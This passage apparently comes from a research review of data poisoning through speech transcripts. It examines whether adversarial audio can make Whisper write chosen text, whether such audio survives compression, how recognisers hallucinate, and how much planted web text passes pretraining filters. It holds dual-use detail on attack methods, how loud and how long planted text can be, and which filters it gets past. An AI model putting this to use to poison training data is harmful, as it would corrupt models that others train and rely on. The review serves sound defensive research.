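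All of these attacks were untargeted, and Nafez and colleagues state that they did not evaluate targeted ones, so their result does not show that chosen text would transfer equally well. Any wrong transcript raises the WER, so an untargeted attack can succeed even if the private model makes different errors from the public one, whereas a targeted attack needs both models to write the same chosen text. Targeted transfer to a fine-tuned copy is more plausible than transfer between Abdullah and colleagues' separately trained models, but none of the studies cited here tested it.

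When Nafez and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on speech recognisers, wav2vec2 and MMS tended to break words into meaningless fragments, which a corpus filter could plausibly catch. Whisper sometimes repeated itself and sometimes wrote fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. An untargeted attack can therefore put believable false text into a transcript, but the attacker does not choose the text.

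Jin and colleagues designed disturbances on an open recogniser, DeepSpeech2, and sent the altered clips to commercial services from the Chinese companies Alibaba and iFlytek, and to Whisper large-v3. Each clip had a target sentence, but for these three systems they counted an attack as successful whenever more than half of the characters in the transcript were wrong. By that measure, the best success rates were about 41% for Alibaba, 65% for iFlytek and 60% for Whisper. Jin and colleagues did not report whether any of the three systems wrote the target sentence.

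The disturbances were also loud. Across the methods they compared, the SNR was between about 8 and 15 decibels, and software that predicts listeners' ratings scored the audio 1.7 to 2.7 out of 5. At 8 decibels the recording has only about six times the energy of the disturbance, so anyone would hear that something was wrong. Loudness alone probably does not explain the errors, because Jin and colleagues' best attacks gave Whisper large-v3 a WER of about 78%, whereas an earlier large model had a WER of only 32.6% in Olivier and Raj's much stronger white noise.

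### Longer texts, longer recordings and current services

Olivier and Raj's five-word command is the longest chosen text that any study cited here demonstrably made Whisper write. A lecture's transcript is far longer, but an attacker might not need to replace all of it, since one false sentence could be enough. Olivier and Raj tested a different task, replacing the entire transcript of a clip. To plant a single sentence, the attacker would have to make Whisper switch from the speaker's words to the false ones and then back. Olivier and Raj's measure of success, exact matching, would also be too strict for a long text, which could contain several wrong words and still convey the attacker's claim.

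None of these studies tested chosen text on long recordings either. LibriSpeech clips are short, and the transcripts in Raina and colleagues' tests averaged about 18 words. The attacker computes a disturbance for a particular stretch of sound. But in a lecture, Whisper may receive a different stretch, because its 30-second window starts a few seconds earlier or later than the attacker expected, or because the builder's software has removed a pause.

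These tests also leave out targeted attacks on newer versions of Whisper. Olivier and Raj attacked the models that OpenAI had released by 2022, before the widely used large-v3 came out. Jin and colleagues tested large-v3, and Nafez and colleagues tested its faster relative, large-v3-turbo, but both teams measured only transcription errors. A targeted attack would probably work on large-v3 too, since its weights are public and its design is similar. It is harder to guess how quiet the attack could be, because the disturbances had to be much louder for the original large model.

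Some older evidence covers closed recognisers. Jin and colleagues report that Devil's Whisper, a method from 2020, successfully attacked Google Assistant, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo. It needed many queries to the system under attack, and those systems listened for spoken commands. None of the studies cited here made a current closed transcription service, such as YouTube's captioning system, write a chosen sentence.

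## Laboratory and field tests: whether crafted audio survives upload and compression

The video platform re-encodes the attacker's upload, and the corpus builder's software may convert, resample and cut the download, so the builder's recogniser receives an altered file. Streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3, according to *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026). Both are lossy codecs, which shrink a recording by permanently discarding part of it.

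MP3 uses a model of human hearing to discard sounds too faint for people to notice. An attacker who wants to escape notice has reason to put the disturbance among those same sounds. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier suggestion that MP3 might therefore remove the part of a recording that carries the attack.

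Some attacks are fragile enough that upload and compression could plausibly break them. Carlini and Wagner found that a little random noise stopped DeepSpeech from producing their chosen phrases, even when the noise was too weak to affect its transcripts of ordinary speech.

### One upload to YouTube

Only one of the studies cited here put crafted audio on a real video platform. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the weights of Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, to hide short voice commands in songs. They took a five-second sample containing the command "open the door", repeated it four times to make a 20-second video, and uploaded it to YouTube. They then played the video's sound through a desktop speaker, and an iFLYTEK dictation app on a phone up to half a metre away transcribed the command.

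The sound had passed through YouTube's processing, a loudspeaker, the air and a phone's microphone, and the app did not use the recogniser the attack was designed for. A corpus builder would transcribe the downloaded file directly, without the loudspeaker and microphone, so the test was harder than bulk transcription in that respect.

This is still weak evidence, because Yuan and colleagues tested one sample, which gave the app four chances to recognize the command, and reported no success rate. They had also chosen a phrase that transferred well from Kaldi to iFLYTEK. In their other tests, the app transcribed "open the door" and "good night" in full but none of "airplane mode on".

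The disturbance was probably loud, too. In the cases Yuan and colleagues measured, samples of this kind survived being played aloud only when the SNR was below 2 decibels, which means the disturbance had more than 60% as much energy as the song. About 65% of the people in their listening survey noticed something abnormal about such samples. None could make out a word of the command, and many blamed the loudspeaker, but a lecture masks a disturbance less than a pop song does.

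The result is also weak evidence about today's recognisers. Yuan and colleagues also tried DeepSpeech, which decoded none of the samples correctly, and Whisper's design differs from those of both DeepSpeech and Kaldi. A dictation app listens for a short phrase, whereas Whisper transcribes half a minute at a time. Yuan and colleagues sent files directly to iFLYTEK's online transcription service, which transcribed "open the door" in full, but they do not report sending it audio that had been through YouTube. Their upload shows that YouTube's processing in 2018 did not always destroy a loud disturbance, but not how often a quiet one would survive now.

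### Studies of ordinary compression

Early laboratory results suggested that compression was a good defence. *ADAGIO* (2018), a tool for trying out attacks and defences on DeepSpeech, showed that MP3 and AMR, a codec for phone calls, could largely remove disturbances that were not designed to survive compression. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, combined compression with other processing to detect attacks on a recogniser with a small vocabulary. Their best combination caught 91.2% of the altered clips, and 93.5% of the clips it flagged were altered. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about the detector.

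In the same year, Carlini and Wagner reported disturbances that still produced the chosen phrase after MP3 compression. These were about 15 decibels louder than their ordinary disturbances, or roughly 30 times the energy. The ordinary ones had averaged 31 decibels below the recording, so the resistant ones would have averaged about 16 decibels below it, close to the loud end of the original range. Carlini and Wagner do not give the MP3 settings or the number of clips. If surviving compression required the same increase on Whisper's original large model, Olivier and Raj's average SNR of 26.6 decibels would fall below 12, and the disturbance would have about a fourteenth of the recording's energy. This is only a rough guess, because the increase needed for Whisper may be quite different.

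Two later studies seem to disagree about how MP3 compression affects adversarial audio. Andronic and colleagues trained four versions of one speech recogniser on speech with different amounts of MP3 compression, and ran an untargeted attack on each. The version trained on uncompressed speech got 17.8% of characters wrong on the original recordings and 62.2% on the recordings altered by the attack. Compressing the altered recordings to MP3 at 24 kilobits per second reduced the error rate to 57.4%. For the other three versions, MP3 compression reduced the error rate on altered recordings by five to seven percentage points.

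The paper's headline reductions are larger, at around 20%, but MP3 compression did not cause all of that. Before compressing the audio, Andronic and colleagues altered the recogniser's numerical representation of the sound and converted the result back into audio, which itself weakened the attack.

Still, MP3 compression seemed to counter the attack in particular, since it made transcription less accurate when the speech contained ordinary noise. For speech in white noise at 10 decibels, for example, the share of wrong characters rose from 32.7% to 51.2% after compression.

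In *aaeCAPTCHA*, Hossen and Hei (2022) altered 500 clips of speech for use in audio CAPTCHAs, the listening puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. They wanted people to be able to solve the puzzles and speech recognisers to fail, even after the clips were compressed. DeepSpeech's word error rate (WER) on the clips was 111.9% before compression, 99.1% after MP3 compression, and between 104% and 107% after Opus, AAC or Speex. It did not transcribe any clip fully correctly in any format, and Hossen and Hei call compression "largely useless" for reducing the errors. MP3 compression raised the WER of Google's transcription service on the same clips from 34.8% to 51.4%.

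The two papers disagree mostly about what counts as success. MP3 compression removed about 8% of the character errors in Andronic and colleagues' main case and about 11% of DeepSpeech's word errors in Hossen and Hei's. Andronic and colleagues counted any reduction in errors as success. Hossen and Hei asked whether compression would let a program solve the puzzle, and the reduction they measured was too small for that.

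Neither study tested a disturbance that was both inaudible and designed to produce a chosen phrase, which is what a poisoner would prefer. Most of Andronic and colleagues' disturbances had more energy than the speech, and Hossen and Hei's had an average SNR of 15.9 decibels. People can hear such disturbances, so a codec that discards inaudible sound is unlikely to remove them. Both attacks were also untargeted, so the errors that remained after compression do not show that a chosen phrase would have survived.

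### Whisper and neural codecs

The best evidence on Whisper comes from a more recent paper by Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026). They ran an untargeted attack on 1,000 clips of audiobook speech, then compressed the altered clips using MP3, Opus or one of three neural codecs, which are neural networks trained to compress sound. They transcribed the compressed clips with the small "base" version of Whisper and another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0.

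| Compression | Kilobits per second | Whisper WER | wav2vec 2.0 WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 8 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 4.5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC (neural) | 4.5 | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi (neural) | 4.4 | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Without any attack or compression, the error rates were 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0. Mimi therefore brought both recognisers most of the way back to these rates. MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's errors but left wav2vec 2.0 with more errors than the attack alone caused.

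The likely reason is the extremely low bitrates. Prescott and colleagues wanted to compare codecs at about the same bitrate, and Mimi cannot go above 4.4 kilobits per second. MP3 and Opus sound very poor at such rates, scoring about 1.5 and 1.4 on an automatic measure of speech quality, compared with 4.64 for the original recordings. Many of the remaining errors probably came from the damaged speech rather than the attack. Roh and colleagues put bitrates in real use at 16 to 192 kilobits per second. At those rates, a codec preserves more of the speech, and probably more of the disturbance. The halving of Whisper's errors is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a video platform.

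The neural codecs have an adjustable level of detail. Against attacks that ignored the codec, an intermediate setting seemed best, because too little detail damaged the speech and too much preserved the attack. Prescott and colleagues then tried two attacks that allowed for the codec. The first turned out to be a weak test of neural codecs. Even with a larger disturbance, Whisper's WER was only about 7% with the neural codecs, compared with 22% for Opus and 59% for MP3. The second attack took better account of how neural codecs work, caused many more errors, and largely erased the advantage of the intermediate setting.

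Someone who measures only the first kind of attack could thus choose a codec setting that helps only if the attacker does not know about it. This matters for uploads because platforms' formats are publicly known. This dependence also weakens the case for corpus builders to compress every recording as a precaution, especially with MP3, which increased errors on ordinary noisy speech and for some recognisers.

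Prescott and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, larger versions of Whisper or recordings other than audiobooks.

### Chosen text after compression

Roh and colleagues tested whether audio could make a model produce text chosen by the attacker. They attacked three audio language models, which take in sound and respond in text, but did not test Whisper. They counted an attack as a success only if the response contained the attacker's exact words. They had full access to each model's weights and designed the attack to withstand compression.

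With Opus compression at moderate bitrates, the attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases on average. It usually did nearly as well with MP3, which the researchers had not used in designing it. A more conventional attack that accounted for compression in the same way and altered the audio about as much never succeeded in more than 26% of cases.

The attack succeeded less often after AAC compression, particularly with speech. In a test with recorded banking requests, it succeeded in at most 2% of cases on two of the models and in 54% to 66% on the third, depending on the bitrate. It generally succeeded more often with music. Since streaming services use AAC, the low rates for speech may be more relevant to a lecture, but they did not hold for the third model.

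Roh and colleagues state that no earlier attack had withstood compression, which overlooks Carlini and Wagner's MP3 result. Their study is much more thorough, however, and is the only one cited here to test how the length of the chosen text affects survival. With 25-second music clips, one model reliably produced targets of up to eight words at nearly all the bitrates tested. Success declined at 15 to 20 words and collapsed at 32. A short false claim would fit within these limits but a paragraph would not, though the exact limits are uncertain because each length was tested on three clips.

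The attack has two large drawbacks for a poisoner. First, in the comparison with the conventional attack, the signal-to-noise ratio was only about 5.8 decibels, so the disturbance had roughly a quarter of the speech's energy. An automatic measure indicated that the words remained intelligible, but they could still sound obviously wrong to a listener. Second, a disturbance made for one of the three models did not work on the other two.

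Other studies of audio models also found that survival varies. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) found that an attack's success after ordinary MP3 or AAC compression depended strongly on the model and the codec. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that MP3 compression could weaken an attack that makes speech models produce overlong answers, and warned that attackers may learn to allow for such processing. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) found that, in models that classify sounds, conventional disturbances weakened after MP3 compression and resampling, while a different kind of attack largely survived. None of these studies tested whether a speech recogniser would write chosen text into a transcript.

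### Resampling, cutting and current platforms

Resampling can also destroy a disturbance. Yuan and colleagues found that reducing the sampling rate by 30% made the attack fail for all of their quieter clips and 92% of the louder ones. But when Hossen and Hei cut the rate from 16,000 samples per second to 5,600, DeepSpeech's WER on their clips was still 88.5%. Both reductions discard sound that a recogniser would normally receive. Whisper works at 16,000 samples per second, as do many of the laboratory recordings, so conversion to that rate would probably do less damage.

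The effect of cutting a recording into windows is a bigger gap in the evidence. The compression studies tested short clips whose start and end the researchers controlled, so they do not show whether a disturbance would also survive a shift in Whisper's 30-second window. A disturbance weakened by compression might also tolerate less of a shift in timing. The studies did not measure either effect on a long recording.

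Roh and colleagues also did not upload anything to a platform. They ran the codecs themselves and reported results for one format at a time, but a video's audio may be compressed in one lossy format by the platform and in another after download. Platforms can also change their formats and settings, so even a good measurement would go out of date.

The most useful figure would be the proportion of altered recordings that Whisper still transcribes as the chosen text after they have actually been uploaded, downloaded and segmented. None of the studies cited here reports this for any current platform. The laboratory results are compatible with a proportion near zero for quiet perturbations in speech and a much higher one for loud perturbations designed to survive compression.

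## Measurements: text that recognisers invent without any attacker

Speech recognisers sometimes produce sentences that nobody said, even when nobody has tampered with the recording. Researchers call this hallucination. Hallucinated text can enter a pretraining corpus by the same route as text planted by an attacker, so anyone looking for planted text would have to tell the two apart.

### Why Whisper writes over silence

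When a recording contains little or no speech, Whisper's decoder relies on learned language patterns. The training data probably makes this worse. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that nobody curated that data by hand. Music or background noise could therefore be paired with unrelated text, and Whisper could learn to associate the two.

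Whisper's standard software has a filter for invented text. The decoder estimates the probability that a passage contains no speech, and the software discards the text if that probability is above 0.6 and the words have a low average probability. But as Aparin and colleagues explain, Whisper often gives invented words a high probability and the absence of speech a low one, so the software keeps the text.

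An experiment in *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the decoder is largely responsible for the invented text. The team ran Whisper large-v3 and Conformer-CTC, a recogniser that depends much less on the words it has already written, on 8,732 short clips of city sounds, such as air conditioners and engines. Whisper wrote something for 99.97% of the clips and Conformer-CTC for 13.52%. Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 attention heads that relate each new word to the earlier ones. When the team switched off three of these heads in every layer, Whisper wrote something for only 24.10% of the clips.

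The encoder seems to contribute too. Aparin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's representation of each sound, which is computed before the decoder writes any text. Given one clip that made large-v3 invent text and one that didn't, the classifier correctly identified which was which about 80% of the time.

### Invented passages in recorded interviews

The best-known measurement on real speech is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 pieces of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service twice in the spring of 2023. Invented passages usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for pieces whose two transcripts differed and contained more words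 than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

They confirmed invented text for 187 pieces, or 1.4%. Across the two runs, 312 of about 26,000 transcripts, or 1.2%, contained invented text. The true rate is probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. In 19%, Whisper added violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; in 13%, it made up names, relationships or illnesses; and in 8%, it added text that imitated a video presenter, thanked viewers or referred readers to a website. In one case, a speaker described a ball coming through a window and landing near a man. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added an invitation to visit the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency. A poisoner would want to attach a fluent, specific sentence like this to an accurate transcript,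 but Whisper added this one without any attacker.

Pauses seem to be part of the cause. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the pieces from speakers with aphasia, who pause more, and 1.2% of those from other speakers. In the pieces with invented text, 29% of the time contained no voice, compared with 26% in the rest. The difference is small, so pauses alone are a poor predictor of invented text.

OpenAI's service had improved by December 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 pieces again and it invented text for only 12. They also tried the pieces on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This comparison is unfair to Whisper because they had chosen pieces on which Whisper had failed, so a rival that failed on different recordings would still have appeared to invent nothing.

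A rate of about 1% per sentence can mean a much higher rate per document. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations, one of which ended with a subtitle credit. If each 30-second window independently had a 1% chance of containing invented text, a 25-minute lecture would have about a 40% chance of containing some. Real failures probably cluster in bad recordings, which would lower that figure.

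Hallucination rates also vary widely with the kind of speech. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 clips from each of several collections and used the language model GPT-4o mini to compare the transcripts with the correct text. GPT-4o mini labelled Whisper large-v3's transcripts as hallucinated for 0.3% of audiobook clips, 10.1% of meeting clips and 17.6% of air-traffic control clips. These rates are rough. On a set of badly transcribed clips, GPT-4o mini's labels matched a human judge's 60% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini also received only text, so it could have labelled a bad mishearing as an invention.

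### Recordings with no speech at all

Invented text is easier to count in recordings without speech, because any words in the transcript must be invented. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files, mostly from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips. They used tags to exclude files with speech, singing or music. Whisper produced text for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3%.

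The ten most common outputs accounted for more than half of this text, with "thank you" making up 24.8% and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. Whisper also output a credit to the volunteers of Amara, a subtitling site, more than 500 times. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts, which often end with them.

Koenecke and colleagues link the same kind of language to reports that OpenAI transcribed a million hours of YouTube for GPT-4. This reverses cause and effect, because Whisper produced those transcripts. The transcripts could have carried invented phrases into GPT-4's training data, but they do not explain where Whisper learned those phrases.

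The rest of the text was much more varied. After removing repetition within each transcript, Barański and colleagues counted 41,231 different outputs, and all but 1,270 appeared only once. These one-off outputs made up about a third of the total.

The same sound did not reliably produce the same text when its length changed. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. At each length, fewer than a third of the invented texts matched what Whisper had written for the original file. Someone who found a noise that made Whisper write a particular sentence could not count on getting it again if a pipeline cut the recording differently.

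Zolkepli reports higher rates. Large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 89.9% of 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds, and 97.0% of 600 music clips, though some of the music may include singing. The figure for silence is imprecise because one clip changes it by 2.4 percentage points. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate was 100% in all three groups.

These rates differ from 40.3% partly because the clips differed in length and content, and partly because the decoding settings differed. Barański and colleagues set Whisper's language to English and kept most of OpenAI's default settings, which include the filter for silence. Zolkepli did not specify a language, and the 100% figure suggests that this filter was not running.

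What researchers count as output matters as well. Three teams have tested large-v3 on the same collection of city sounds, UrbanSound8K, and got three different rates:

- Wang and colleagues counted any output at all and got 99.97%.
- Aparin and colleagues counted clips that Whisper's own probabilities would let through as speech and got about 96%.
- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, counted text that remained after the filter for silence and got 76.08%.

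Most of the invented text is too short to harm a pretraining corpus. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the clips as the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the invented outputs were longer than five tokens. The rate of invented sentences would be more useful than the overall rate, but few of these papers report it.

### What happens when a pipeline cuts recordings to speech

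Corpus builders mostly transcribe speech, so failure rates on pure noise overstate their problem. Zolkepli's search of existing collections is closer to their situation. It found failure rates of 54.70% on uncut YouTube clips (AudioSet) and 0.41% on podcasts and videos cut to speech (GigaSpeech).

Other collections had failure rates between these two or below both. The rate was 2.94% for meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.39% for conference calls and 0.05% for parliamentary speeches.

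The search covered only obvious repetition and words where nobody spoke, so it missed some failures. Neither test would usually have caught a false sentence next to real speech, like the one about FEMA, so the rate of 0.41% is probably too low for GigaSpeech. Zolkepli also reports that large-v3 wrote words for 99.9% of a set of real recordings without voices. That figure is too high to use as a general rate, since most of those recordings were in the set because large-v3 had already failed on them.

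A recogniser can invent text even when the speech is clear, if the recording also has long stretches without speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. Whisper repeated itself or wrote a known stock phrase in 0.3% of cases when the added sounds lasted one second, and in 44.5% when they lasted thirty seconds. The transcript of a clearly spoken lecture could therefore include text invented during the opening music or closing applause, unless those parts are removed first.

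### Remedies and what they cost

Voice activity detection removes the parts of a recording that contain no speech. In another test on speech with added sounds, Barański and colleagues detected hallucinations in 21.3% of Whisper's transcripts, and the word error rate was 104.8%. Silero, a voice activity detection program, reduced these figures to 0.2% and 8.0%, while another program, WebRTC, reduced them only to 12.5% and 68.3%. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of just 61% for Silero on a collection of environmental sounds, so a good deal of noise could still reach the recogniser.

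Another remedy is to delete known hallucinations from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of these phrases, leaving out common expressions such as "thank you" because people really say them. Removing the listed phrases and repeated passages lowered the WER to 17.1%, and doing this after Silero lowered it to 6.5%. Their table also shows no remaining hallucinations, but only because they counted just repetitions and listed phrases as hallucinations, and the method deletes both.

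Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got much less from this approach. Their phrase list reduced the rate on city sounds only from 76.08% to 75.41%. They built it from just 1,200 clips, so a longer list might have done better, but any list will miss sentences that its makers have never seen.

Other researchers have changed the recogniser itself. Some fine-tune it on non-speech sounds paired with empty transcripts. Others use steering, which leaves the trained weights unchanged but shifts the model's internal activity, as it runs, away from patterns that tend to come before invented text. The table shows results for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, and the effect on transcription of clear English speech from audiobooks.

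| Remedy | Tested by | Clips with invented text | WER on clear speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning three attention heads | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Switching off the same heads | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
| Steering the encoder | Aparin and colleagues | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Steering the decoder when silence is fairly likely | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
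| Steering the decoder all the time | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |

The teams counted invented text differently, so their starting rates differ and their final rates are not directly comparable. Fine-tuning only three heads seems to offer the best trade-off between reducing invented text and keeping recognition accurate. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole decoder on noise, invented text almost disappeared, but the model lost its ability to recognise speech, with a WER of 100%.

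Tests on English audiobooks can also miss damage to the transcription of other speech. The encoder steering in the table raised the share of wrong characters on one set of Chinese speech from 9.29% to 59.92%. Aparin and colleagues suggest this is partly because the tool they used to find the patterns had not been trained on Chinese. Steering the decoder all the time made Whisper reject 10.50% of the audiobook clips as silence, compared with 2.86% for the selective version.

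Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also tested WhisperX, which runs voice activity detection before Whisper. Across three collections of sounds, it produced invented text for an average of 5.24% of clips, slightly more than the 4.09% for selective steering. But it rejected none of the audiobook clips, and its WER on them was only 2.67%. Ordinary voice activity detection is probably a better choice than selective steering for most corpus builders.

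Fine-tuning can make a model invent less text but also transcribe less real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper large-v3-turbo whose training included sounds without speech. It wrote words for 9.3% of the non-speech clips, compared with 80.7% for the original. But it recovered 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 68.0% for the original, and wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a sound or word was repeated.

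Zolkepli tried to avoid this by fine-tuning large-v3 on silence and noise with empty transcripts, and on synthetic speech of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for only one of the 42 silent clips, and the share of spoken phrases it recovered rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. However, English WER rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and errors again increased more in other languages. The average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

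*CrisperWhisper* (2024), another modified version of Whisper, is designed to produce word-for-word transcripts with accurate timings. When tested on the recordings from *Careless Whisper*, it invented no harmful text but got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Its developers could remove the repetitions by deleting words that it had timed at less than 50 milliseconds.

Hospitals and courts can't accept a recogniser that drops 3% of what people say, but people collecting text for pretraining can, because there is plenty more speech to transcribe. Corpus builders could therefore use stricter settings than most of these researchers recommend, as long as the deleted speech doesn't come mainly from particular languages or speakers.

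### Newer recognisers

Several newer systems share the problem. For *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,000 clips of noise, silence and speech too faint to make out, choosing clips that were likely to cause trouble. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of them, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. The team's own recogniser, which estimates how reliable the sound is before transcribing it, did so for 4.5%. The paper's title refers to whispered speech, and Xu and colleagues did not report a result for OpenAI's Whisper on these clips, so the test doesn't show whether the newer systems invent text less often than Whisper.

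On real speech, Atwany and colleagues found that some alternatives to Whisper hallucinated more often. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 10.1% of the meeting clips, compared with 14.9% for Qwen2-Audio and 46.2% for the large SeamlessM4T model. Encoder-only recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0, had fewer hallucinations relative to their other errors, which is consistent with the decoder's learned language patterns being a major cause. But they made so many errors overall that their hallucination rates were often still higher than Whisper's, and one version of wav2vec 2.0 hallucinated on 22.7% of the meeting clips.

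Some newer recognisers were trained partly on Whisper's transcripts. Two of NVIDIA's, for example, were trained on the company's Granary dataset, which includes such transcripts. Zolkepli argues that Granary's filter for suspected hallucinations cleans the data but leaves almost no examples in which the correct transcript is empty, so a model trained on it may still hallucinate as Whisper does. This is plausible, but Zolkepli tested only versions of Whisper. NVIDIA also added sounds without speech to the training data of one of its two models to reduce hallucinations.

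Atwany and colleagues found mixed results for Distil-Whisper, a family of smaller models trained on Whisper's transcripts. One of these models hallucinated less than Whisper large-v2 on meetings (11.2% against 15.8%) but more on air-traffic control (29.6% against 19.6%).

### Telling accidental text from planted text

None of these studies measured how much invented text is in a pretraining corpus, though Zolkepli's comparison of speech collections comes closest. For a corpus transcribed entirely with Whisper, it would be easy to get a rough minimum by counting stock phrases such as the credit to Amara's volunteers. Hardly anyone reads that credit aloud, so nearly every copy would be invented. Estimating the total would require comparing a sample of transcripts with their recordings.

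If even 1% of the Common Pile's YouTube transcripts contained an invented passage, almost 10,000 documents would be affected. An investigator who found a sentence that nobody had spoken would therefore have good reason to suspect a recognition error before an attack.

The wording of invented text would partly help to tell an attack from an accident. Accidental text is mostly thanks, subtitle credits and filler, so a specific claim about a company or a medicine would look different. But a single odd sentence would be weak evidence of an attack, because a third of the inventions in Barański and colleagues' test appeared only once, and some of those in *Careless Whisper* included names and websites. The same unusual claim in hundreds of unrelated transcripts would be much more suspicious, since the accidental text that recurs consists of stock phrases rather than detailed claims.

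Atwany and colleagues included a set of adversarial recordings in their tests, and Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 49.8% of them. An attacker who tried and failed to plant a sentence might therefore leave behind text that looks like one of Whisper's ordinary mistakes.

Hallucination shows that a recogniser can add fluent, unspoken text to a transcript, but it does not let an attacker choose the words. Choosing them would still require a targeted attack, which the remedies described here were not designed to stop. Voice activity detection would keep an altered lecture because someone is speaking in it, and a list of stock phrases would not contain the attacker's sentence. Steering and fine-tuning might have some effect, but their developers tested them on noise and ordinary speech, not on audio crafted to produce chosen text.

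## Training experiments: what planted text must survive and how much of it is needed

False text in transcripts can change what a language model does only if it gets through the corpus builder's filters and enough of it remains in the training data. The evidence on both conditions comes from experiments in which researchers planted text in copies of web pages or directly in the training data. None of the studies cited here tested either condition with text from altered audio.

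### How much planted text gets into a corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, estimates how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a pretraining corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that an outsider can add text to the page, that the crawler's software captures that text, and that the page passes the corpus builder's filters.

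$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

To estimate the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many open corpora. They found comment systems on 3.4% of the pages. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing online and instead replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own text. They then processed the pages with software used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

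The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols then passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that remained, so the filters together passed about 5.5%. The overall estimate is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

The poisoned share of documents would reach 0.13% only if someone tried to comment on every page in the crawl. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, but this comparison makes the threat sound larger than it is. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 randomly chosen pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

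The figure is low mostly because few pages have comments. Of the comments that appear on a page, about 4% reach the corpus. The 3.4% figure may also be too high, since some sites block automated posts in ways that don't show in an archived page. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment systems accepted posts from people without an account.

The planted text had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing those comments. They also had a language model repeatedly revise planted text using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve its survival. The filters evaluated whole pages, and most pages failed for reasons unrelated to the comment. Similarly, one false sentence in a long, accurate lecture transcript would probably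 pass or fail with the rest of the transcript.

HalfLife also found that planting text through advertisements doesn't work, even though advertising networks let outsiders put content on millions of pages. Among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, the researchers found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser would fill only when someone opened the page. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in frames that the crawler could not read, and none of the text it could read came from an advertiser.

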